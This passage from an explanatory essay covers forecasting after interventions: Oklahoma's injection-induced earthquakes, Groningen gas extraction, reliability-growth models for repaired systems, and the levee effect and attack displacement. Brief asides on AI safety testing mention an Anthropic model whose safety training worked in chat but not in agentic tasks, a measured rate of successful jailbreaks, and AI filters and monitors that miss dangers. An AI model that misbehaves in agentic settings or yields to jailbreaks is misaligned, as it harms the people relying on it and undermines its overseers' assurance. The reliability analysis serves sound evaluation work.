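Here τ is the stress pushing the fault's sides past each other, μ is the coefficient of friction, σ is the stress clamping them together, and P is the water pressure inside the fault. Injection raises P. Many basement faults were already close to slipping, so a small increase was enough.

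The pressure spreads quickly through the Arbuckle but slowly through the basement, so it reaches the faults late. Because it spreads by diffusion, a fault twice as far away takes about four times as long to respond. Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback (2018), in *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas*, found that earthquake rates typically followed changes in injection by several months. In a few places, earthquake rates peaked up to ten years after local injection did, because most of the pressure came from large wells further away.

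For the same reason, the effects of injection continue after companies cut back, as the pressure that has already built up keeps spreading to new faults. Langenbruch and colleagues calculated that even after companies had halved injection, pressure in most of the basement would keep rising through 2020, though more slowly.

Pressure may not be the only cause of the earthquakes. Injection can also strain rock well beyond the reach of the water, and very salty wastewater can sink because it is denser than the water already underground. Murray and colleagues think all of these probably act together, so a model that includes only pressure could wrongly predict where or when earthquakes will occur.

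### The seismogenic index

Shapiro and colleagues introduced a simple way to link injection to earthquakes in 2010:

log N(≥M) = log V + Σ − bM

The logarithms are to base 10. N(≥M) is the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, and V is the volume of fluid injected, in cubic metres. The constant b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. If b is 1, earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more are a tenth as common as those of magnitude 3 or more. Σ is the seismogenic index, which measures how strongly the local faults respond to each cubic metre of fluid. It is higher where faults are more numerous or closer to slipping.

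Suppose companies inject 100 million cubic metres in a year at a site where Σ is −3 and b is 1. For magnitude 3, log N is 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, so the model predicts 100 earthquakes. For magnitude 5, log N is 0, so it predicts one. If large earthquakes follow a Poisson process, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Halving the injection halves both expected numbers, but the chance of a magnitude 5 earthquake falls only to 39 percent.

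A forecaster can estimate Σ from small earthquakes and then calculate what earthquakes to expect from injecting another volume of fluid. This works while injection is steady or rising. But the formula wrongly implies that earthquakes stop as soon as injection does, because it leaves out the pressure still spreading through the rock.

Langenbruch and colleagues therefore replaced the injected volume with the rate at which pressure rises at each fault, which they calculated with a model of underground water flow. They found that the number of earthquakes grew with the square of this rate, so halving the rate would cut earthquakes by 75 percent. By March 2018, injection had fallen by about half from its peak and the earthquake rate by about 80 percent. The drop in earthquakes need not be exactly 75 percent, because pressure at depth lags behind injection.

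They also estimated Σ separately for each part of the region. It varied by about two units, so the same rise in pressure could cause 100 times as many earthquakes in one place as in another. Companies could therefore reduce the hazard by moving injection to less sensitive areas, even if they injected the same total amount.

### Forecasts made after Oklahoma cut injection

In March 2015, Oklahoma's state regulator asked operators to check whether 347 wastewater injection wells reached too close to the basement rock, and to plug the bottom of any that might. Injection in the state began to fall in mid-2015, partly because oil prices had dropped. In early 2016 the regulator ordered cuts in the volume injected.

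Langenbruch and Zoback published their first forecast that November. They used the seismogenic index for the period of rising injection and a version of Omori's law for the decline. Under Omori's law, which seismologists developed for aftershocks, the earthquake rate falls in proportion to time raised to the power −p. They set p at 2, so tripling the elapsed time would cut the rate to a ninth. They expected earthquakes to return to their historic level in about five years, according to Stanford University.

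Goebel and colleagues objected that p was probably between 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.2, the rate would still be more than a quarter of its original value after the elapsed time tripled. According to UC Santa Cruz, they put the chance of a moderate earthquake in 2017 at 80 percent, compared with 37 percent in the original forecast, and found no sign that the hazard would return to historic levels by 2025.

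The early evidence favoured the faster decline. Langenbruch and Zoback (2017), in *Response to Comment on “How will induced seismicity in Oklahoma respond…”*, compared their forecast with eight months of new data. In the first five months of 2017, earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more were about 75 percent less frequent than in 2015, as their model predicted. No earthquake reached magnitude 5 that year. This outcome is about three times as likely with a 37 percent chance of such an earthquake as with an 80 percent chance, which is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

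The critics were closer on how long the problem would last. Oklahoma had 29 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in 2021, 97 percent fewer than in 2015 but still about 15 times the historic average. The Oklahoma Geological Survey's *2025 05 Seismicity Bulletin* (2025) lists two for May 2025, and the next four monthly bulletins list four more in total. That pace would give about 14 a year, or seven times the historic average. Some of these earthquakes may have occurred outside the area where regulators cut injection, so the state totals may overstate the forecast's error.

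The 2018 forecast by Langenbruch and colleagues covered three years and assumed that injection would stay constant after March 2018. The table compares this forecast with later counts and with a forecast that repeats the 2017 count of 302.

| Year | Magnitude 3 or more, Oklahoma | Forecast from pressure model | 2017 count repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 195 | 190 | 302 |
| 2019 | 65 | 130 | 302 |
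| 2020 | 39 | 100 | 302 |

The forecast region included a strip of southern Kansas and left out parts of Oklahoma, but this probably matters little, since Langenbruch and colleagues counted 294 earthquakes there in 2017. The pressure model was almost exactly right for 2018. In each of the next two years, it predicted two to two and a half times as many earthquakes as occurred, an error far too large for chance to explain. It was still much more accurate than repeating the old count, which was nearly eight times too high by 2020.

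The later error could have come from the assumption that companies would keep injecting as much as they did in March 2018. If they injected less, the model might have given better results with the true volumes. The regulator did issue ten more directives on Arbuckle wells in the years after 2016.

The model may also have left out part of the intervention. It spread injection evenly through the depth of the Arbuckle, but operators had plugged the deepest part of more than 200 wells. According to the Seismological Society of America, Skoumal and colleagues estimated that Oklahoma's 2024 earthquake rate would have been 4.4 times higher without this plugging. Langenbruch and colleagues estimated Σ from earthquakes before and after most of the plugging. If shallower injection causes fewer earthquakes per cubic metre, their estimate of Σ was too high for later years.

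In *Hydromechanical earthquake nucleation model forecasts onset, peak, and falling rates*, Norbeck and Rubinstein (2019) calculated pressure from injection data and combined it with laboratory-based laws for how friction changes as a fault begins to slip. In their model, the earthquake rate takes longer to adjust when stress builds more slowly, so the delay changes after injection is cut. The model outperformed a standard statistical model based only on past earthquakes.

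Norbeck and Rubinstein gave no forecast for 2018 to 2020, so Langenbruch and colleagues ran the model with constant injection. They found that it predicted too slow a decline in earthquakes after the cuts. They were testing a rival to their own model, but later data support their finding, since earthquakes declined even faster than their own model had forecast.

None of this shows how much Oklahoma's regulators contributed to the decline. Murray and colleagues say that nobody can separate the effect of the regulators' orders from that of the oil market. *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* adds that the number of earthquakes per cubic metre tends to level off at injection sites whether or not anyone intervenes. A conditional forecast can work without separating the effects of regulation and the oil market, because a given cut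 in injection has the same effect on pressure whether a regulator or a low oil price caused it.

### The Pawnee earthquake

On 3 September 2016, months after regulators had ordered cuts to wastewater injection, the largest earthquake ever recorded in Oklahoma struck near Pawnee, at magnitude 5.8. The number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more fell from 901 in 2015 to 619 in 2016, but the number of magnitude 5 or more rose from zero to three.

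This doesn't mean that the cuts failed. The 2018 forecast implies about one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more for every 480 of magnitude 3 or more. At that ratio, the chance of at least one magnitude 5 earthquake in a year would have fallen only from about 85 percent in 2015 to 72 percent in 2016. There were three in 2016. The chance of three or more was about one in seven, so this isn't enough to show that the ratio had changed.

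Langenbruch and Zoback calculated that their model gave a 28 percent chance of an earthquake at least as large as Pawnee between 2009 and May 2017. They had estimated b from earthquakes through the end of 2015, so they had not adjusted it to fit Pawnee. The model also predicted 1.21 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2017 to 2022, with a 30 percent chance of none. None had occurred by mid-October 2022. Neither this absence nor the Pawnee earthquake is strong evidence about whether the cuts worked, because large earthquakes are too rare to test an intervention within a few years.

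The risk also lasts after small earthquakes become uncommon. Murray and colleagues counted four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2009 to 2021, and the Seismological Society of America counted five by November 2024.

The Pawnee earthquake also changed the intervention. Regulators shut 32 wells and reduced injection at 35 others, and in March 2017 they capped the daily volume for each Arbuckle well across a large area. A forecast made in August 2016 could not have included these measures. When a bad event leads people to strengthen a safeguard, later risk depends partly on which events happen first.

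### Why USGS forecast only one year ahead

The US Geological Survey's national hazard model, which building codes rely on, estimates earthquake shaking over 50 years and leaves out man-made earthquakes. *2016 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* (Petersen, Mueller and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-year period for man-made earthquakes because economic and policy decisions can quickly change how much fluid companies inject underground. The hazard would have changed by the time officials adopted a new building code to address it.

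USGS calculated future earthquake rates from recent ones, without using injection data. It gave most weight to the previous year and assumed rates would stay roughly constant. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* points out that this also assumes industrial operations won't change. The forecast therefore cannot show what would happen if regulators cut injection by a third.

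For 2016, the USGS put the chance of damaging shaking at 5 to 12 percent in north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas, similar to parts of California. Petersen, Moschetti and colleagues (2017) reported in *2017 One‐Year Seismic‐Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* that all 21 Oklahoma earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more that year fell within this highest-hazard area. The forecast had the right location, but earthquakes had been occurring there for years.

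A better test is whether the percentages were right. If each place in the area had a 5 to 12 percent chance of damaging shaking, roughly that share of the area should have experienced it. Petersen and colleagues estimated that 9.1 percent did, or 5.5 percent counting only earthquakes of magnitude 4.7 or more, and both figures fit the forecast. However, these estimates come from a model of how shaking spreads, and the uncertainty in that model allows anything from 2.8 to 17 percent for the larger earthquakes alone.

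The forecast did worse where activity changed. North Texas and north Arkansas had no earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 or more in 2016, although USGS had forecast a raised hazard there based on the previous year's activity. Rates were also lower than forecast in the other areas USGS examined. When a hazard is falling, a forecast based on last year's rate will tend to be too high every year. USGS suggested adding a forecast based on the latest six months, which would respond faster but rely on fewer earthquakes.

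Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2018) report in *2018 one‐year seismic hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States* that almost all earthquakes in 2017 again occurred in the highest-hazard regions. They counted 429 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in Oklahoma that year, while Murray and colleagues counted 302. A forecast of 420 would be very close to the first count but far above the second, so forecasters need to fit and test a model with the same catalogue. The forecast for 2018 again relied on recent rates, and Oklahoma's count fell by another third that year.

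Later work suggests that injection data would have helped. *Forecasting induced earthquake hazard using a hydromechanical earthquake nucleation model* (Rubinstein, Barbour and Norbeck, 2021) found that hazard forecasts made from such data were more accurate than forecasts based on earthquake statistics alone.

### A forecast for each production plan at Groningen

Gas extraction causes earthquakes at the Groningen field in the Netherlands. Removing gas lowers the pressure in the sandstone, which then compacts under the weight of the rock above. The compaction is uneven, so it strains the faults that cross the field. In 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake near the village of Huizinge damaged many homes and led the government to limit production.

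The field's operator then had to estimate the hazard for its proposed production plans. Its engineers calculated how each plan would change the pressure and compact the rock. They used these results to estimate how many earthquakes to expect, how strongly the ground would shake and how buildings would respond. This let the government compare the risks of producing more or less gas before it chose a limit, which it could not have done with a forecast based only on last year's earthquakes.

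The government cut production several times. Earthquakes became less frequent but did not stop, and in January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck near Zeerijp. Like the Pawnee earthquake in Oklahoma, it happened during the cuts and led to stricter measures. The government decided to end production, and regular production stopped in October 2023. Earthquakes have continued since then because pressure is still evening out across the field.

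These repeated cuts make the early forecasts hard to score. If the government soon replaced the plan that a forecast assumed, we can't judge the forecast by the number of earthquakes that followed unless someone reruns the same model with the amount of gas actually produced.

### What made conditional forecasts possible

Forecasters in both places could measure what drove the earthquakes. In Oklahoma, regulators collected injection volumes for hundreds of wells, and these volumes began to fall several months before the earthquake rate did. The delay helped forecasters because part of the hazard over the next few years depended on water already underground.

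Forecasters also had a physical link between injection and earthquakes to work from. When injection began to fall, Oklahoma had no record of how its earthquakes would respond to a large cut, but the physics of water pressure gave forecasters a reason to expect a delayed decline instead of an immediate stop. They still had to estimate some of the model's values from data. Langenbruch and colleagues say that their model would have predicted the rise, peak and fall in earthquakes if they had estimated Σ only from data up to 2011. That test is weakened by their use of later data elsewhere in the model. They chose the basement's permeability, which controls how fast pressure spreads, to match the later earthquake record, and took the squared relationship from data up to 2017. The 2018 to 2020 forecast is a fairer test, and its results were mixed.

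Frequent small earthquakes let forecasters estimate the local response quickly. Langenbruch and colleagues needed only two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more within ten kilometres to get a useful estimate of Σ. To forecast large earthquakes from small ones, they also needed b to stay the same through the intervention. Between 2014 and 2017, it changed by no more than its margin of error. Ordinary failures would not predict hard ones in this way under the AI filter in the earlier example, because the filter stopped a much larger share of the ordinary failures.

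Finally, forecasters needed to know what people planned to do. Langenbruch and colleagues could give yearly forecasts through 2020 only by assuming a level of injection, which companies and regulators could change. They designed the model so that anyone could calculate a new forecast from a different injection plan. USGS didn't need a long-term plan because it forecast one year at a time, but even one year was too long in north Texas and north Arkansas.

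## How much should a repair lower the estimate?

Oklahoma's forecasters could calculate the effect of a cut in injection because they had a physical model of how pressure spreads. Engineers who repair a radar or a computer program usually have no such model. They have a list of the failures found in testing and a set of repairs, and they need to estimate the new failure rate before the repaired system has run for long. A developer who applies a training fix to an AI model is in much the same position.

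Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. Weapons makers and software engineers have estimated it since the 1960s.

### The power-law model

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane plotted the total number of failures in tests of aircraft accessories against the total hours of testing. With both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly along a straight line. The statistician Larry Crow turned this pattern into a Poisson process in 1974. After T hours of testing, its failure rate is:

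λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

The expected number of failures by time T is μT^β, where μ sets the overall level and the exponent β sets how the failure rate changes. The rate stays constant if β is 1, falls as testing continues if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. Under this formula, the current rate is always β times the average rate so far.

Suppose μ is 2 and β is 0.5. After 100 hours the team has seen about 20 failures, an average of 0.2 an hour, but the current rate is 0.1. The rate halves each time total test time quadruples, so it falls to 0.05 an hour after 400 hours and 0.025 after 1,600.

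Repairs make a system more reliable; testing alone doesn't. β therefore reflects how quickly the team finds and fixes faults as well as how many faults there are. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of defence testing, criticises the model for treating improvement as continuous. The failure rate stays level while the design is unchanged and drops when the team makes a repair.

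Improvement can also stop. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a well-known set of 56 failures with a simpler model, in which a short period of early failures is followed by a constant failure rate. A forecaster who extrapolated a power-law curve from such a record would predict improvements that did not happen.

### Counting failures that have not happened yet

Test teams often save their repairs until the end of a test and make them all at once. The failure rate then drops in a single step, and the test record can't show how large the step is. Crow's projection estimates it. In the version given in the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, the formula is:

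new rate = λ_A + Σ(1 − dᵢ)λᵢ + μ_d × h(T)

Here λ_A is the rate of failures that the team has decided not to repair, often because a repair would cost too much. Each repairable kind of failure *i* had a rate of λᵢ during the test. Its fix effectiveness, dᵢ, is the share of that rate that the repair removes, and μ_d is the average fix effectiveness. The last factor, h(T), is the rate at which new repairable kinds of failure were still appearing when the test ended.

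Suppose a system fails 0.10 times an hour. Failures the team won't repair account for 0.02 of this, and repairable ones for 0.08. A repair lowers the rate of the failure it targets by 70 percent on average, and new kinds of failure are still appearing at 0.03 an hour.

| Part of the new rate | Calculation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left alone | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Unrepaired part of repairable failures | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
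| Correction for kinds not yet seen | 0.7 × 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Projection | | 0.065 |

The repairs lower the rate from 0.10 to 0.065. A team that ignored the unseen kinds would get 0.044, about a third too low.

The second row takes 70 percent off the full 0.08, which covers every repairable kind, including those that haven't appeared. The team could not have repaired the unseen kinds, so the third row adds back the 70 percent taken off them. Calculating the two groups separately gives the same answer. Repairs reduce the rate for kinds that have appeared from 0.05 an hour to 0.015, and adding the full 0.03 for unseen kinds and the 0.02 left alone gives 0.065.

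The unseen kinds must have a combined rate of 0.03, because any failure they cause is by definition of a new kind. The 0.08 includes them, even though the team calculated it from observed failures. If a kind of failure occurs once in a 400-hour test, the team estimates its rate as one per 400 hours, but many such kinds are much rarer and turned up by chance. On average, the team overestimates the total rate of the observed kinds by exactly the combined rate of the unseen kinds.

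The handbook works through a simulated test of 400 hours with 42 failures. The team would not fix ten of them, and the other 32 came from 16 repairable kinds. Adjusting only for repairs to the kinds that had appeared gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0446 an hour for the repaired system. Including the unseen kinds raises the estimate to 0.066, which lowers the expected time between failures from about 22 hours to about 15.

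The lower figure is still useful as the rate the team would reach if it kept testing until every repairable kind of fault had appeared and fixed each one equally well. The Department of Defense calls this the growth potential. In the first example, even perfect repairs would leave a rate of 0.05, half the original, because faults contributing 0.02 are left alone and faults contributing 0.03 are still unseen.

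### Where the 70 percent comes from

According to the handbook, estimates of fix effectiveness often rest largely on engineering judgement. In the example, changing the average effectiveness from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the projection from 0.065 to 0.075, and changing the average to 0.9 lowers the projection to 0.055. The estimated share of failures removed by the repairs therefore ranges from 25 to 45 percent, depending on whose judgement the forecaster accepts.

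Test data usually can't show how much a repair reduced the failure rate from a single fault. If a fault caused an average of two failures per 400 hours, there would still be a 14 percent chance of seeing none in the 400 hours after a useless repair. The National Research Council found no established way to put confidence limits on projections of this type. It warned that a programme shouldn't rely on such a projection to show that it has met its reliability target when the test results fall well short, and suggested further testing or an independent engineering analysis.

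A forecast may also need a separate estimate of fix effectiveness for each setting. Safety training corrected an Anthropic model in chat but not in agentic tasks, so an average across the two would have been too low for chat and too high for agentic tasks.

### Faults that fail once in 5,000 years

Repairs usually bring smaller gains as testing goes on. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports tests of a military-style command and control program. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The power-law model would give about the same growth in that average with β at 0.47.

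Teams tend to find and repair the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and repairing them prevents fewer failures. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM reported that about a third of the faults in data from large software systems each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every year and 1,000 faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. Together they cause 1.2 failures a year. Repairing the frequent fault prevents 83 percent of those failures. The rare faults still cause one failure every five years, and the team would have to find and repair 500 of them to halve that rate.

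Wide use makes rare faults easier to find, but it doesn't increase how much each repair lowers the failure rate. If 10,000 copies of the program are running, each rare fault causes about two failures a year, so repairing it prevents two of the 2,000 such failures that users suffer annually. An AI service that handles millions of sessions may also keep producing new failures, and its developer could fix hundreds of them with little effect on the overall rate. If the rare failures share a cause, the developer would do better to find a repair that works on many kinds at once.

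### Repairs that add faults

Crow's projection assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults. If each of the 16 repairs in the handbook's example had a 5 percent chance of adding a fault that causes one failure per 100 hours, the expected failure rate would rise from 0.066 to 0.074 failures per hour.

Repairing a fault that rarely causes failures can add more failures than it prevents. Suppose every repair removes its target completely but has a 5 percent chance of adding a fault that causes a failure every ten years. On average, each repair then adds 0.005 failures a year. Repairing a fault that causes a failure every year is still worthwhile, since it prevents one failure a year. But repairing one of Adams's 5,000-year faults prevents only 0.0002 failures a year, so the expected harm is 25 times the benefit. The repair breaks even for a fault that causes a failure once in 200 years.

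Adams concluded that once software has been in use long enough, a typical user should deal with most newly found defects only after running into them, instead of installing every fix in advance. Littlewood and Strigini cite the same work as evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

They also point out that most growth models treat fixes as perfect or average out the setbacks. A model can easily allow for a fix that does nothing, but one that adds a fault is much harder to allow for because there is no limit to how bad the new fault could be. For a safety-critical system, they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterward without a failure that the fix caused.

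### Criticism from defence testing

The National Research Council panel's more basic objection to growth models was that hours of testing are often a poor guide to reliability. A thousand hours of gentle use may reveal less than ten hours of hard use. The models also generally don't account for test conditions. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. A growth model would show this as a decline in reliability. Moving tests from the field to an undemanding laboratory could make reliability appear to improve when it hasn't.

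The panel accepted the models for planning how much testing a new system will need, because so little is known at that stage that no other method is clearly better. It also accepted them for tracking progress if engineers check the assumptions, though it doubted that they beat ordinary regression. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that they fail beyond the very near future. The panel had not carried out that validation, so its expectation is a judgement from experience.

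Littlewood and Strigini were more optimistic about software. They thought accurate predictions were possible in many cases if the test inputs resembled real use, the target was modest, and analysts first checked which of several models had predicted that program's earlier failures well. Both sources therefore base trust on a record of successful predictions. The panel's criticism applies less to Crow's projection than to a long extrapolation of the power-law curve, because the projection looks only one step ahead. But the projection requires an estimate of how effective the fixes are, which the curve doesn't.

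### What a run without failures can show

The most direct evidence about a repaired system comes from running it. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/n. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 0.1 percent. The same rule gave the earlier limit of one successful jailbreak per 570 hours, after 1,700 hours without one.

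It takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million trials. After n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n if there were no failures and about 4.7/n if there was one. If the team then repairs the fault that caused the failure, a strict assessor would start counting trials again from zero, because the repaired system is a different one.

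The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 prompts, each worded in ten ways, and the ten versions always succeed or fail together. The 3,000 trials then count as only 300, so the limit is 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) argues that assessors can't be certain of independence in practice and gives a way to include that doubt in the calculation.

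These limits become severe when the required failure rate is very low. US aviation guidance calls for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, although it exempts software faults from that number. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an assessor could conclude about such a system from testing alone, starting with no opinion about its failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is:

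t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. An even chance of running for a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine.

An assessor can start with a more favourable opinion based on the quality of the design. But an assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics wouldn't make up for the missing evidence. They proposed designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it that much. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry ruled out assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000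 demands, however good it seemed.

### Evidence from before the change

Restarting the estimate from zero after every repair throws away information. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) notes that repeating substantial road testing for every new version of a self-driving car seems unaffordable. But adding the old version's miles to the new version's assumes that the change did not affect the car's safety.

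Regulators already accept arguments that fall between the two. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists some of the terms used in licensing, such as "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent". French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. These rules don't specify how much testing the old system's record can replace.

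Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated this with conservative Bayesian inference in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before looking at the test results. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the result is the worst answer that any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

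In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The table compares the failure probability this assessor arrives at with the one reached by an assessor who ignores the old system and initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely.

| Tests of new system, all passed | Worst case using old evidence | Ignoring old evidence |
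|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps a great deal after ten tests but hardly at all after 1,000. With more tests, the conservative figure never falls below 0.1 percent, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was any better than that. The figures in the right-hand column can go lower only because they are calculated from one particular belief instead of the worst case. Littlewood and colleagues found that the floor disappears if the assessor thinks the old system may have been perfect. That belief can be reasonable for a small, simple program, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

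They also found that using the old system's estimate as a starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose that, before testing, the old system was equally likely to fail in 0.01 percent of uses or in 10 percent. After it passed 50 tests, its expected failure probability would be about 0.06 percent, because a system that fails 10 percent of the time would almost certainly have failed at least one test. Now suppose a repair would lower the 10 percent to 2 percent and leave the better case unchanged. The repaired system is at least as good in both cases, but after it passes 50 tests its expected failure probability is 0.54 percent, about nine times higher. Passing is weaker evidence of safety here because a system that fails 2 percent of the time has a good chance of passing all 50 tests. The same could happen with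 a training fix that removes an AI model's most obvious failures.

A change in operating conditions raises similar problems even if the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. Their assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, since difficult situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4 percent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 90 percent. The winter record adds as much confidence as about 120 more summer scenarios would, so roughly eight winter scenarios count as one summer scenario, and further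 winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for future work.

Old evidence is also less useful if the log doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. The paper shows that a log which counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An AI monitor can also raise false alarms or miss real dangers.

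Operators can also limit how much depends on the estimate while they collect new evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a company first puts a few self-driving cars on the road. Each period without a failure supports a conservative prediction for the next period, and the company expands the fleet only as far as that prediction justifies.

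## When does protection move harm or increase exposure?

Protection can move harm or increase exposure when people or other living things respond to it. Families build houses behind a levee, attackers pick a different target, and bacteria that a vaccine doesn't cover replace those it removes. A model of the safeguard alone leaves out such responses. Storms don't respond to a dam in this way, nor does a radar respond to a repair.

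### Building behind the levee

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its floodplain. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White argued that flood defences encouraged people to settle on floodplains, so damage kept growing even as governments spent more on protection. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

Suppose a levee cuts a town's yearly chance of flooding from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If a flood would do $50 million of damage, the expected loss falls from $5 million a year to $500,000. If the town then grows until a flood would do $500 million of damage, the expected loss is back at $5 million. The levee may still have been worth building, because the town benefits from using the land. But a forecast that held exposure constant would predict only a tenth of the actual expected loss.

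Knox (2022) points out that US flood losses were much higher in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, despite billions of dollars spent on defences. That fits White's argument, but it is weak evidence because the country also became richer and more populous, so losses would probably have risen even without levees.

Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*, call the levee effect well documented. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, considered earlier work on it mostly speculative and tried to measure it across the United States. They used a national database of thousands of levees and about 70 years of yearly land-use maps to compare urban growth before and after each levee's construction, both in the floodplain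 it protects and in the surrounding county. After construction, growth sped up more behind the levees than in the counties as a whole.

A town may grow after getting a levee because the whole region is growing, and comparing it with the county helps account for that. The comparison can't rule out that officials built levees where they already expected a city to expand. The study also measured urban land area, which is only a rough guide to the cost of a flood.

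The effect was stronger in the central and western United States, and in some counties urban growth slowed after a levee was built. The effect also weakened over the decades and eventually reversed, which Ding and colleagues attribute to better regulation. A forecaster therefore can't apply a growth rate from levees built in the 1950s to a new levee.

Regulation can also increase exposure. Sacramento faced federal building restrictions when its levees no longer met the 100-year standard, so a levee that meets the standard can remove a legal barrier to building as well as make people feel safe. Nicholas Pinter, a geologist quoted by UC Davis, calls the levee at Natomas, in the Sacramento area, a "field-of-dreams levee" because it attracted new development. He recommends levees only for property that is concentrated, valuable and already in place. *Brisbane's Q100 flood risk assessment* (Tangney,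 2016) argues that the city's council avoided cautious assumptions about Wivenhoe Dam to allow as much building on the floodplain as possible.

### Hijackings and other attacks after 1973

Hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in the five years to 1972, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*. On 5 January 1973, US airports began screening every passenger. Hijackings fell sharply, and economists asked whether would-be hijackers did something else instead.

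Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, fitted a vector autoregression to quarterly counts of several types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. This is a set of equations that predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type. They also gave each equation a variable that switches on when a policy begins, much like the safeguard term in the Poisson model. Its coefficient gives the policy's immediate effect on that type of attack.

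The eventual effect can be larger than the immediate one, because part of a change in one quarter carries over into the next. If screening immediately prevents three hijackings a quarter and 40 percent of any change carries over, the eventual reduction is 3/(1 − 0.4), or five a quarter. In the full model, changes also carry over from one type of attack to another.

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. When the United States fortified its embassies, attackers seized fewer buildings but killed more people in assassinations. Bocchino writes in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that attackers had begun to target embassy staff outside the grounds. According to NSF, the US science-funding agency, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of buildings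 may have led to fewer incidents but greater harm to people. A forecaster who counted only incidents could therefore mistake a deadlier pattern for an improvement.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period, usually three months, while other kinds of attack rose by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

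These figures suggest that the other attacks cancelled out the benefit, but can't establish it. The second figure averages results for assassinations, bombings, hostage-taking and deaths, some of which overlap, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the change in total attacks. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably count many of the same events. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), one of the earliest studies, also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds, but it shares authors with the 1993 study.

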